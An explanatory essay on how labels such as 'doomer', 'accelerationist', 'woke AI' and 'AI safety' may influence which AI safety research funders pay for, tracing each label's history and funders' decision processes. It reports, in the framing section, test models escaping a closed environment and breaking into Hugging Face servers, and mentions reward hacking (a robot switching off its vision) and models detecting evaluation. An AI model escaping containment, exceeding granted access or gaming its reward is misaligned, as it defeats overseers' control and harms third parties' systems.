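# How the Framing of AI Risk Affects Which Safety Research Gets Funded

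## Risk claims, labels and sources of money

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. It includes experiments on how AI models behave, audits of systems that banks or police forces already use, and studies of law and economics. Philanthropists, governments, companies that build AI, and venture capital firms fund it. None of them can fund everything, so each has to judge which dangers matter most, and people disagree sharply about that.

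A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the word is mostly an insult. An "accelerationist" (or "e/acc") wants faster AI development with fewer restrictions. "Woke AI" is a pejorative for systems or research that the speaker thinks carry progressive political values, and people often apply it to work on bias and fairness. Anyone who uses one of these labels implies a view of what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Some critics think such wording influences which research gets funded.

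Many researchers use the label "AI safety" only for catastrophic-risk research, which aims to prevent large-scale disaster, and call research on damage that AI does now "AI ethics". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more capable than people, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned such worries into five technical problems. The 2025 paper also stresses the influence of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

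The label "AI safety" does not match the work under it well. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 AI safety papers, of which only 28, or 1.3%, dealt with catastrophic risk. The share that mentioned harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold. Most abstracts described what a model does, such as producing a forbidden output. A paper on tricking a chatbot may help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one, so the 1.3% is probably a better guide to how researchers describe their work than to what the work is good for.

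### The risks and the research each one calls for

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, judged in February that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones. The research it calls for includes tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. Both appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list that scientists from 13 countries drew up partly to inform research funding.

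Misuse means a person does harm with AI's help. For cyberattacks, the Singapore list includes harder tests of offensive skill and tools that find and patch flaws before attackers reach them. For biological weapons, it includes screening of commercial DNA orders and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do alone. Misuse falls on both sides of the divide between safety and ethics, because it covers both plots to release a pathogen, which would be a catastrophe, and fake sexual images of real people, which already have many victims.

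Research on discrimination requires a different sort of researcher. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) describes journalistic investigations of people's experience of algorithmic discrimination and tools for assessing a system's effect on people's basic rights. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp work at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Research on misinformation requires field tests and ways to detect and trace machine-made content. AlgorithmWatch field-tested chatbots around elections in Germany and Switzerland and found that their safeguards often failed to recognise regional candidates.

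Job loss is mainly a matter for economists, who disagree about its likely size. The *International AI Safety Report* found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Concentration of power, the worry that a few firms will own infrastructure everyone depends on, calls for work in competition law and political science. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They list concentration of power among the problems that critics say lose resources because of talk about runaway AI.

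A funder who worked only from the expert lists would miss some of the six risks. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. The Singapore list covers only technical research, and none of its policy areas is about discrimination or job loss.

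### What framing means

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) gave a precise definition to a word that communication researchers had long used loosely. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (easier to notice and remember) in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of a problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. As an example, Entman described how American reporters during the cold war picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

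Entman retells an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how much framing can matter. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one option would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% took the certain option. When the experimenters described the same certain option as 400 deaths, only 22% took it.

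In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped a closed environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), a story by Associated Press reporters, opened with a machine that breaks free and acts on its own. For a remedy, it quoted Nate Soares, co-author of a book that predicts human extinction from AI, who called the episode a "warning shot to not make them smarter" and wanted global collaboration. Twelve days later Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) covered the same incident and a similar one at Anthropic. It described the problem as avoidable human error and the cause as badly built test environments, and it quoted a security executive who saw "preventable security mistakes" and no "autonomous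 rebellion". Its remedy was better-secured test environments, which a growing number of startups sell.

ABC News and Axios both reported that the company had relaxed its safeguards for the test, but they put different things first. A funder would come away from ABC News thinking about how to halt or align powerful models, and from Axios thinking about how to lock down a test environment. Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, a funder who drew different conclusions from the two stories would not necessarily be inconsistent, because the stories also contain somewhat different facts and expert opinions. Such differences make framing effects harder to prove in politics than in a laboratory.

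Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence readers, who bring their own beliefs to it. But he also argues that once most people accept a term, it can hold a frame in place, because a speaker who avoids it may lose credibility or not be understood. Grant applicants face the same problem when they choose between "fairness", "security" and "safety".

### Who pays, who decides and what they read

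In philanthropy, a small number of people decide what gets funded. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff investigator usually finds the potential grantee, studies the project for one to three months and writes up the case for it, which senior staff and leadership then approve or reject. An outside funding partner makes the legal decision, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. The decision therefore depends mainly on an internal memo by someone who has already spent weeks on the subject. The staff also create grantees. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post from spring 2026, describes how they identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start the project. It estimates that one new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their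 first year.

In another philanthropic model, a single donor takes grant recommendations from outside advisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software entrepreneur, in a Main Track, a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. The tracks build values into the process before any application arrives. Soares was a Main Track recommender. When one person can both supply newspapers with a frame and advise a donor on grants, it is hard to say that the public frame caused the grant. For its 2026 round, the fund published Tallinn's statement of priorities as guidance for applicants.

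Governments fund safety research through grants to universities and others, and through institutes that do their own research. Panels of scientists have traditionally had great influence over American grants, but an executive order of August 2025 changed that. Arnold & Porter's *Executive Branch Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that senior political appointees must now approve discretionary grants and check them against the administration's priorities. Peer review may continue but no longer decides the outcome. Government Executive (2025) reported that appointees review each grant twice, when the agency announces the funding and when it makes the award. Of all the people who decide on safety research, these appointees are the most likely to react to a label, because the order tells them to look for political fit.

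In companies, management sets the budget for safety teams, and outsiders see little of the reasoning. The best public clue is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a company describes how it will manage risks as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Several developers also released models that year with extra safeguards, after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological weapons. On this account, test results prompted the safeguards, but framing could have influenced the earlier choice of which dangers to test for.

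Venture investors will fund safety research if somebody will buy the result, as with the startups that now secure AI test environments. They have little reason to fund a study of discrimination that no customer has ordered. Companies can also make danger part of their pitch to investors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that OpenAI has stressed the dangers of its models throughout its history, and that investors take this talk as a sign of the models' power.

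Some grants also come from more than one channel. Governments, companies, venture investors and philanthropists jointly back Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them.

### From frame to funded project, and three rival explanations

The claim under test has several steps. Someone frames AI risk in a way that draws attention to some dangers and away from others. A funder whose attention shifts in this way decides differently, and a project gets money it would not otherwise have got, perhaps at another project's expense.

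A theory from the study of science and society holds that shared visions of technology's future, called "sociotechnical imaginaries", shape institutional agendas and funding priorities. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps and finds that each proposes a remedy to match its framing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction, calls for strict international limits; the investor Marc Andreessen calls for unrestrained growth; and the Distributed AI Research Institute calls for technology answerable to marginalised communities. The comparison shows that frames come with remedies, but three texts cannot show that any funder acted on one.

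Loi and colleagues go further and argue that speculative talk of disaster pulls attention and resources away from present harms. Evidence on whether it diverts attention is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how such talk affects institutions' agendas and funding.

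A match between how people describe AI risk and which research gets funded could have other explanations. AI progress may drive both. In 2026 the Singapore list added a heading on making society more resilient to AI failures because incidents had multiplied and prevention had proved insufficient. That addition can be explained without a change of vocabulary. Funding may instead follow donors' fortunes and long-held beliefs, regardless of press coverage. Or the funding may shape the framing, rather than the other way round. Loi and colleagues point to an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. In the discussion under the hiring post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker named "strategic communications" among the areas for which staff develop strategy.

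Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Frames move money | Grants shift towards the research that a frame favours, some months after it spreads, even when AI systems have not changed |
| AI progress moves both | Talk and grants rise together after new models or incidents, among funders with very different politics |
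| Donors' wealth or beliefs | Totals follow the donor's assets, and the division among topics holds steady while public talk changes |
| Money pays for frames | Payments to advocates, fellowships or media projects come first, and the new wording starts with their recipients |

The obvious way to test whether a risk claim affected funding is to compare their timing, but funders work with a delay. Coefficient Giving's own figures imply roughly two to six months between the start of a typical investigation and payment, so a grant that appears in the same month as a public uproar is probably not a response to it. Staff shortages can also hide an effect. According to the hiring post, without enough grantmakers, millions "will just sit in an account for another year". A surge of concern might then leave the totals unchanged at first. One reader doubted this and named five organisations that could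 each use more money. A grantmaker replied that some are waiting for staff time and others want a wider mix of donors.

Cases where a government changes its vocabulary overnight are more informative, because AI systems don't change at the same time. But a new administration usually brings new priorities too, so even these cases don't isolate the effect of the wording. The cleanest test would be to send each funder the same proposal in one of two wordings, chosen at random.

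Displacement is a fall in funding for one kind of research because attention or funding for another has risen. A smaller share for present-harm research is not enough to show displacement, because a share can shrink while the amount grows. Funding must drop below what it would otherwise have been. Researchers may also relabel the same work to suit a funder. If a team replaces "fairness" with "reliability" in a grant title, a keyword count will show a cut to fairness research, even if the work is the same. Only comparing the team's methods and data before and after can show whether the research changed.

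## Where the labels "doomer", "accelerationist" and "woke AI" came from

In 2015, the people trying to turn AI safety into a research field mostly avoided alarming words. That January, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works to reduce existential risk, held a conference in Puerto Rico, and on 11 January *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced that leading researchers had signed a joint letter. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), the signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

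The wording was mild enough for people who later fell out to sign the same document. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed, as did Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2023 LeCun urged scientists who did not believe in extinction scenarios to speak up.

Within days, on 15 January, Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, announced a gift of $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's aims, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Although the gift came soon after the letter, Musk's own beliefs are the likelier cause, since he had already called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014. The letter's wording may have mattered more to the applicants, who could take the money without endorsing a prediction about AI's future.

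"Alignment" dates from the same period. As people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recall it, they and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were looking in 2014 to replace the institute's phrase, "Friendly AI". Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". Russell suggested "alignment", and the institute replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in its draft research agenda between 23 October and 20 November. It later emerged that Russell meant AI with good goals that defers to people, while people at the institute also meant the term to cover confining a system or limiting its abilities.

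Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) avoided dramatic language in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because they thought the public focus on accidents involving superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They used the example of a cleaning robot instead. If the robot is rewarded only for speed, it may knock over a vase on the way, and if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. A machine learning group could run experiments on such failures without taking a view on extinction.

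This is close to relabelling, since Amodei and colleagues expected the same problems to matter more as AI grew more capable. But the new words also changed the work by steering researchers towards experiments on existing systems. Amodei and colleagues also limited the scope of the work, leaving privacy, fairness and economics to others while saying they strongly supported research on them.

### "AI ethics" and the companies

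"AI ethics" had different sponsors. Microsoft, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and from 2017 a $27 million fund based at MIT's Media Lab and a Harvard research centre paid for academic projects. Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in the Media Lab's AI ethics group for 14 months, argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that companies promoted the phrase to avoid legally enforceable limits on their products. In his view, they would accept voluntary principles or mild rules requiring technical fixes, but not bans. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and several other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied elsewhere for laws requiring tests for bias.

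Ochigame's best evidence is a private message in which Joichi Ito, who ran the Media Lab, complained that the Partnership would "water down" the lab's criticism of software that predicts which defendants are safe to release before trial. The message supports the charge against the Partnership better than the one against the whole field. Ochigame acknowledges that Microsoft scientists published on algorithmic fairness in 2012, well before the corporate campaign, and that some of the later research was useful.

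Research under the same heading also hurt the companies. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, at the Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and campaigners used the result to argue for bans on facial recognition. Gebru later co-led Google's ethical AI team and lost that job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. By then many people associated "AI ethics" with the companies' critics, which was a reversal within about four years if Ochigame is right about the phrase's origins.

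### How "accelerationist" changed sides

The British critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" for a position he rejected: that things must get worse before they get better, so the way out of capitalism is to push it until it tears itself apart. The novelist Roger Zelazny had already used "Accelerationist" for a faction in *Lord of Light* (1967). Shaviro (2015), in *Accelerationism Without Accelerationism*, dates Noys's coinage to 2010, and *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, traces it to his book of that year, *The Persistence of the Negative*. But Monoskop, a wiki for the arts and humanities, lists a blog post by Noys titled "Accelerationism" from October 2008.

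Others soon adopted the word as the name of a political programme. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing accelerationist manifesto, which argued that the left should take over advanced technology instead of retreating from it. *On Accelerationism* (Turner, 2016) reviews the movement's books, including *Inventing the Future*, in which Srnicek and Williams looked forward to a world without work. The right-wing version came from the philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism and technology as a single process that was escaping human control and welcomed its escape.

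*The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) describes two later uses of the word "accelerationism". Violent people on the far right use it for attacks they hope will bring on a racial conflict. In the technology industry, it continues as effective accelerationism.

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the announcement of "e/acc" to a May 2022 tweet by a user called Beff Jezos. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* found the earliest posts on 31 May and 1 June. It also found a newsletter that distinguished the idea from effective altruism, which the name plays on, and from right-wing accelerationism. In a March 2023 Twitter conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos recalled that the group had bonded over "ripping on" effective altruists and AI safety.

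The theory behind effective accelerationism (e/acc) came from physics. On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from the hypothesis that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that extract energy from its surroundings, and they presented faster technological growth as a continuation of that process. Even if the physics is right, a person can accept it without wanting to speed up technological growth.

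In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, an interview transcript, Beff Jezos says he started the movement because "memes are upstream of capital and technology", meaning that culture decides which technology people buy, vote for and produce. He was acting on the belief that framing affects where money goes. He also had an interest in the outcome. Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of a company that designs AI hardware.

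### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and d/acc

The movement gained a wealthy backer in October 2023, when Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). The manifesto lists Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land among its "patron saints" and declares a belief in accelerationism, which it defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development.

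Andreessen argues that societies that stop growing fall into fights over a fixed stock of wealth. He writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that growth has to come from technology. He thinks markets direct technology best because knowledge of what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central planner can collect it. He adds that markets spread the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create.

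Andreessen thinks AI matters most because more intelligence helps with every other problem. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and wartime friendly fire, so slowing it down would cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both counts in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

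The argument about delay is serious. If AI will cure diseases, people will die in each year that it comes late, and anyone who proposes a pause has to take those deaths into account. But this favours speed only if faster AI does not cause the disaster that safety researchers fear. The manifesto does not address this objection. Andreessen had answered it in June 2023, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called it a category error to think that AI would decide to kill people, arguing that a machine has no wants. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI system can come to pursue goals that its makers did not intend, and the growth argument does not bear on that question.

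The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen says are ideas and not people. The list includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability", which he describes as names for one "demoralization campaign". Researchers who study extinction and researchers who study discrimination often see each other as rivals for attention, but an investor who accepted the list would see no difference between them.

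Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on 27 November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delay usually costs lives, but he thought AI was an exception because it could displace humans as the most capable species. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "differential". He wanted people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and air filters against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims.

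Buterin offered d/acc as a position that both camps could join. It is also easier to turn into a list of grants than either "doomer" or "e/acc", because it names things to build. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies favour defence. A program that finds software flaws, for example, can help attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first. Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough against superintelligence, and in January 2025 he suggested legal liability and, as a last resort, a way to temporarily cut the world's supply of computing power.

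### "Doomer", from oil to OpenAI

By 2008 "doomer" was a common name on internet forums for people who expected society to collapse when oil ran short. Some called themselves doomers and swapped advice on surviving the collapse. In September 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon character called the Doomer, a gloomy man in his twenties who had stopped trying. He was one of a series of characters with names modelled on "boomer". People in climate politics began using the word soon afterwards. Some climate scientists used "doomist" for writers who thought catastrophe was inevitable, and accused them of encouraging people to do nothing.

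By the time "doomer" reached the AI debate, it suggested a person who had given up, which fits badly with people who campaign for treaties and pay for research. It came to mean someone with a high "p(doom)", a half-joking term for one's estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe, though people differ widely on how high that estimate must be. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen applied the label to AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers alike, and wrote that they "are paid to be doomers". By 2025, opponents of AI regulation were making the same accusation about money when they spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

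Many people called "doomers" dislike the word. They object that outsiders chose it, usually to mock them, and that it turns an estimate that new evidence might change into an identity that people defend. "AI pessimist" is a possible replacement, but it would also cover critics such as Gebru, who expects AI to do a great deal of harm but scorns talk of extinction.

Others accept "doomer" for lack of a better term. Yudkowsky thought that "AI safety" now meant short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund, so he promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, which few people adopted. His complaint is slight evidence for the rival explanation, that funding shapes the terminology. One participant in the arguments over "doomer" reported that people at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of the research the term was meant to ridicule, used it without malice as shorthand for a cluster of views.

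In August 2023 Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, wrote that he was a doomer, but "basically e/acc" about everything except the attempt to build AI with human-level general abilities. Three months later he was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, after its board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following Wednesday Altman was back with a new board. *Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023) presented the affair as a clash between "two tribes", and Prospect, a British magazine, presented it similarly early in 2024.

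The story made both labels familiar to people who had never followed AI, but there is little evidence for it. The board's stated reason for the dismissal concerned Altman's honesty. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly withheld information and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman was also not clearly on the accelerationist side. Waite noted that Altman had warned loudly about AI himself, and in May 2023 Altman signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

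### "Woke AI"

"Woke" began in Black American speech as praise for being alert to racial injustice, and it spread widely with the Black Lives Matter protests after 2014. By about 2020, American conservatives were using it mainly as an insult for progressive politics in general.

People began calling chatbots "woke" within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In December Musk wrote on Twitter that training AI to be woke was deadly. In January 2023 the conservative magazine National Review ran an article titled "ChatGPT Goes Woke", which complained that the chatbot would make up a story in which Hillary Clinton beat Donald Trump in 2016 but not one in which Trump won in 2020. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 tests of political orientation and reported that its answers came out left-leaning on 14 of them.

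The "woke AI" complaint was that a system treats some people's views unfairly because of how its makers trained it. AI ethics researchers had made the same kind of complaint about race and sex for years. People who used the "woke AI" label also blamed progressive staff for imposing their values in the name of safety, and they wanted those values removed. Rozado's tests support the claim that the models have a political lean, but they don't show its source. It could come from the text a model learns from or from the company's later adjustments.

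The most damaging example came in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini model for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and some of the soldiers were Black or Asian. Google stopped the model from generating pictures of people, and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. In this case the critics were right that the absurd results came from an adjustment engineers had made to counter one kind of bias.

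By then the complaint, which began as a reader's grievance about a chatbot, was moving into party politics. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, partly on the grounds that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In July 2025 an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" restricted which AI models federal agencies could buy.

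### TESCREAL and the critics' own labels

Critics of the AI industry have coined labels too. The best known is "TESCREAL", which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, and Torres treats the next three movements as varieties of transhumanism. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning, and they influenced effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

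Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their shared dream of a perfected future drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, doomers and accelerationists belong to the same tradition and disagree only about tactics. In *The real AI fight*, Doctorow (2023) similarly argues that effective altruists and effective accelerationists agree on "something genuinely stupid", the belief that language models are on the way to becoming superintelligent.

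People placed in the bundle object that it combines groups with opposite aims. Someone who wants a treaty to stop superintelligence and someone who wants to build it as fast as possible may share some reading, but they would fund entirely different things. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the term works like a conspiracy theory because it infers a common plan from old associations and leaves out the socialists and feminists who have held some of the same ideas. Others object to the link with eugenics, which few of today's effective altruists would recognise in their own views.

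Gebru and Torres can reply that movements can share an ancestry without agreeing, and that the same people appear in several of them. The signatories of the 2015 letter include Bostrom, who co-founded a transhumanist association, Ben Goertzel, who wrote a cosmist manifesto, and Toby Ord, who founded an effective altruist organisation. But LeCun also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, so the list of signatories is little evidence of shared beliefs. The history helps explain where donors' ideas came from, but it is a poor guide to what any one donor will fund.

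Almost nobody called themselves a TESCREAList before Gebru and Torres coined the word as a criticism. According to Prospect, Andreessen now does.

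## How labels merge different claims about risk

People use "doomer" for anyone who worries about an AI catastrophe, but the people it describes disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, when it would come, how it would happen and what to do about it. Listeners often assume they agree on all of these. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%, and he runs Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable models. Vitalik Buterin has said 12%, and he wants faster work on defensive technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky says more than 95% and wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A funder who agreed with all three that the risk is real would still have to choose between very different programmes.

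Labels usually merge claims gradually. A word starts out describing people who hold one belief. Because those people tend to know each other and share other beliefs, the word comes to cover those beliefs too. An argument against one of the beliefs then looks like an argument against all of them. For example, "doomer" covers both people who worry that AI will turn on humans and people who worry that terrorists will use it to make a pathogen. Andreessen's argument that a machine has no wants is an objection to the first worry, but even if he is right, a terrorist could still use AI to make a pathogen.

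### Three senses of "doomer"

In its mildest sense, "doomer" means someone who thinks human extinction from AI is plausible enough to act on. Hundreds of experts and executives took that position in May 2023, when they signed a statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists.

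This position doesn't require much confidence. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician, explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. That figure depends on the guess that mathematicians could make that much difference.

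In a stronger sense, a doomer thinks extinction or something comparable is probable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has put the probability at 70–80%. In the strongest sense, a doomer thinks it is nearly certain. Yudkowsky thinks so, as does the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the probability at 99.9% or more. Yudkowsky's claim is conditional, as in the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

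Some people fit more than one sense of a label. Hinton has put the risk at 10–20% when he allows for other experts' views, and at more than 50% when he goes by his own impression. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) cites two estimates of extinction by the blogger Scott Alexander, one in five and one in three. The higher one comes from a post about why Alexander is less of a doomer than others.

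The same confusion appeared in news coverage after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his message that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave his own estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his claim as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejects extinction by 2030, which answers Coxon but not Hubinger. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could permanently lose control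 of AI and still be alive, so the headline goes further than his statement.

Shendruk mainly objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is fair, and a percentage is even less useful without the event, date and conditions it refers to. Two people who both say "10%" may disagree about what will happen, when, and under what conditions.

People who use the same label may also have different mechanisms in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates AI that pursues the wrong goals, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competition that rushes unsafe systems into use. These may have different causes and call for different safeguards. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that the mechanisms require different levels of capability. Most stories about AI with the wrong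 goals assume a system at least as capable as people in general, while misuse does not require one. For example, researchers have shown that a program built to design medicines could instead propose thousands of possible chemical weapons.

Funders can ask about each risk separately, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did in a survey of 272 experts. The experts rated harm from false information and harm from AI with dangerous capabilities as about equally severe on average (3.44 and 3.49 out of 5), but they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The dangerous capabilities category still combines malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so a funder could not tell from the 21.5% which of them to study.

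### Three activities called "woke AI"

The "woke AI" label covers at least three activities. One is measuring whether a system makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with software that guessed people's gender. Another is content moderation, or deciding what a model will refuse to produce. For example, National Review objected that ChatGPT would invent a Clinton victory in 2016 but not a Trump victory in 2020. A third is tuning how a model depicts groups, which led Gemini to generate images of Black and Asian German soldiers.

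A company can do any of these well and the others badly. A chatbot that refuses jokes about one political party and allows them about the other has a moderation problem, but that is no evidence about whether a hospital's software misses more cancers in Black patients. Researchers also use different tests for the two problems. They can check a moderation rule with pairs of requests that differ only in the party named, and an error rate by running the software on patients whose diagnosis is already known.

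People can reasonably distrust all three at once. The same staff may be responsible for all of them, and someone who distrusts how they tuned a model's pictures has some reason to distrust their measurements. Measurement also leads to political choices. Once a test has found a gap, the makers can collect more data, warn doctors, set different thresholds for different races or withdraw the product, and people who accept the finding may object strongly to a remedy. But distrust of a measurement is a reason to have someone else repeat it, and the "woke" label discourages that.

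People have also used the Gemini pictures to support opposite arguments. Conservatives treated them as proof of woke AI. Swoboda and colleagues describe them as inaccurate and biased. They cite Google's response, in which its chief executive called the pictures "unacceptable", as evidence that companies do attend to present harms.

### "AI safety" as a label

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, separated three things that "AI safety" can suggest: the safety of systems already in use, AI ethics, and "existential safety", the prevention of human extinction. A self-driving car can kill its passengers without threatening humanity as a whole. A method that makes the car safer might also work on much more powerful AI and so help prevent extinction. If it works only on the car, it may give people false confidence about later systems.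 Fairness and accountability are not usually classed as safety, but Critch and Krueger thought they could become important to human survival if AI gained enough influence over the world.

They also observed that most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, and that researchers tend to explain it in terms of the smaller problems because those are more concrete. This helps explain why only 1.3% of AI safety papers dealt openly with catastrophic risk.

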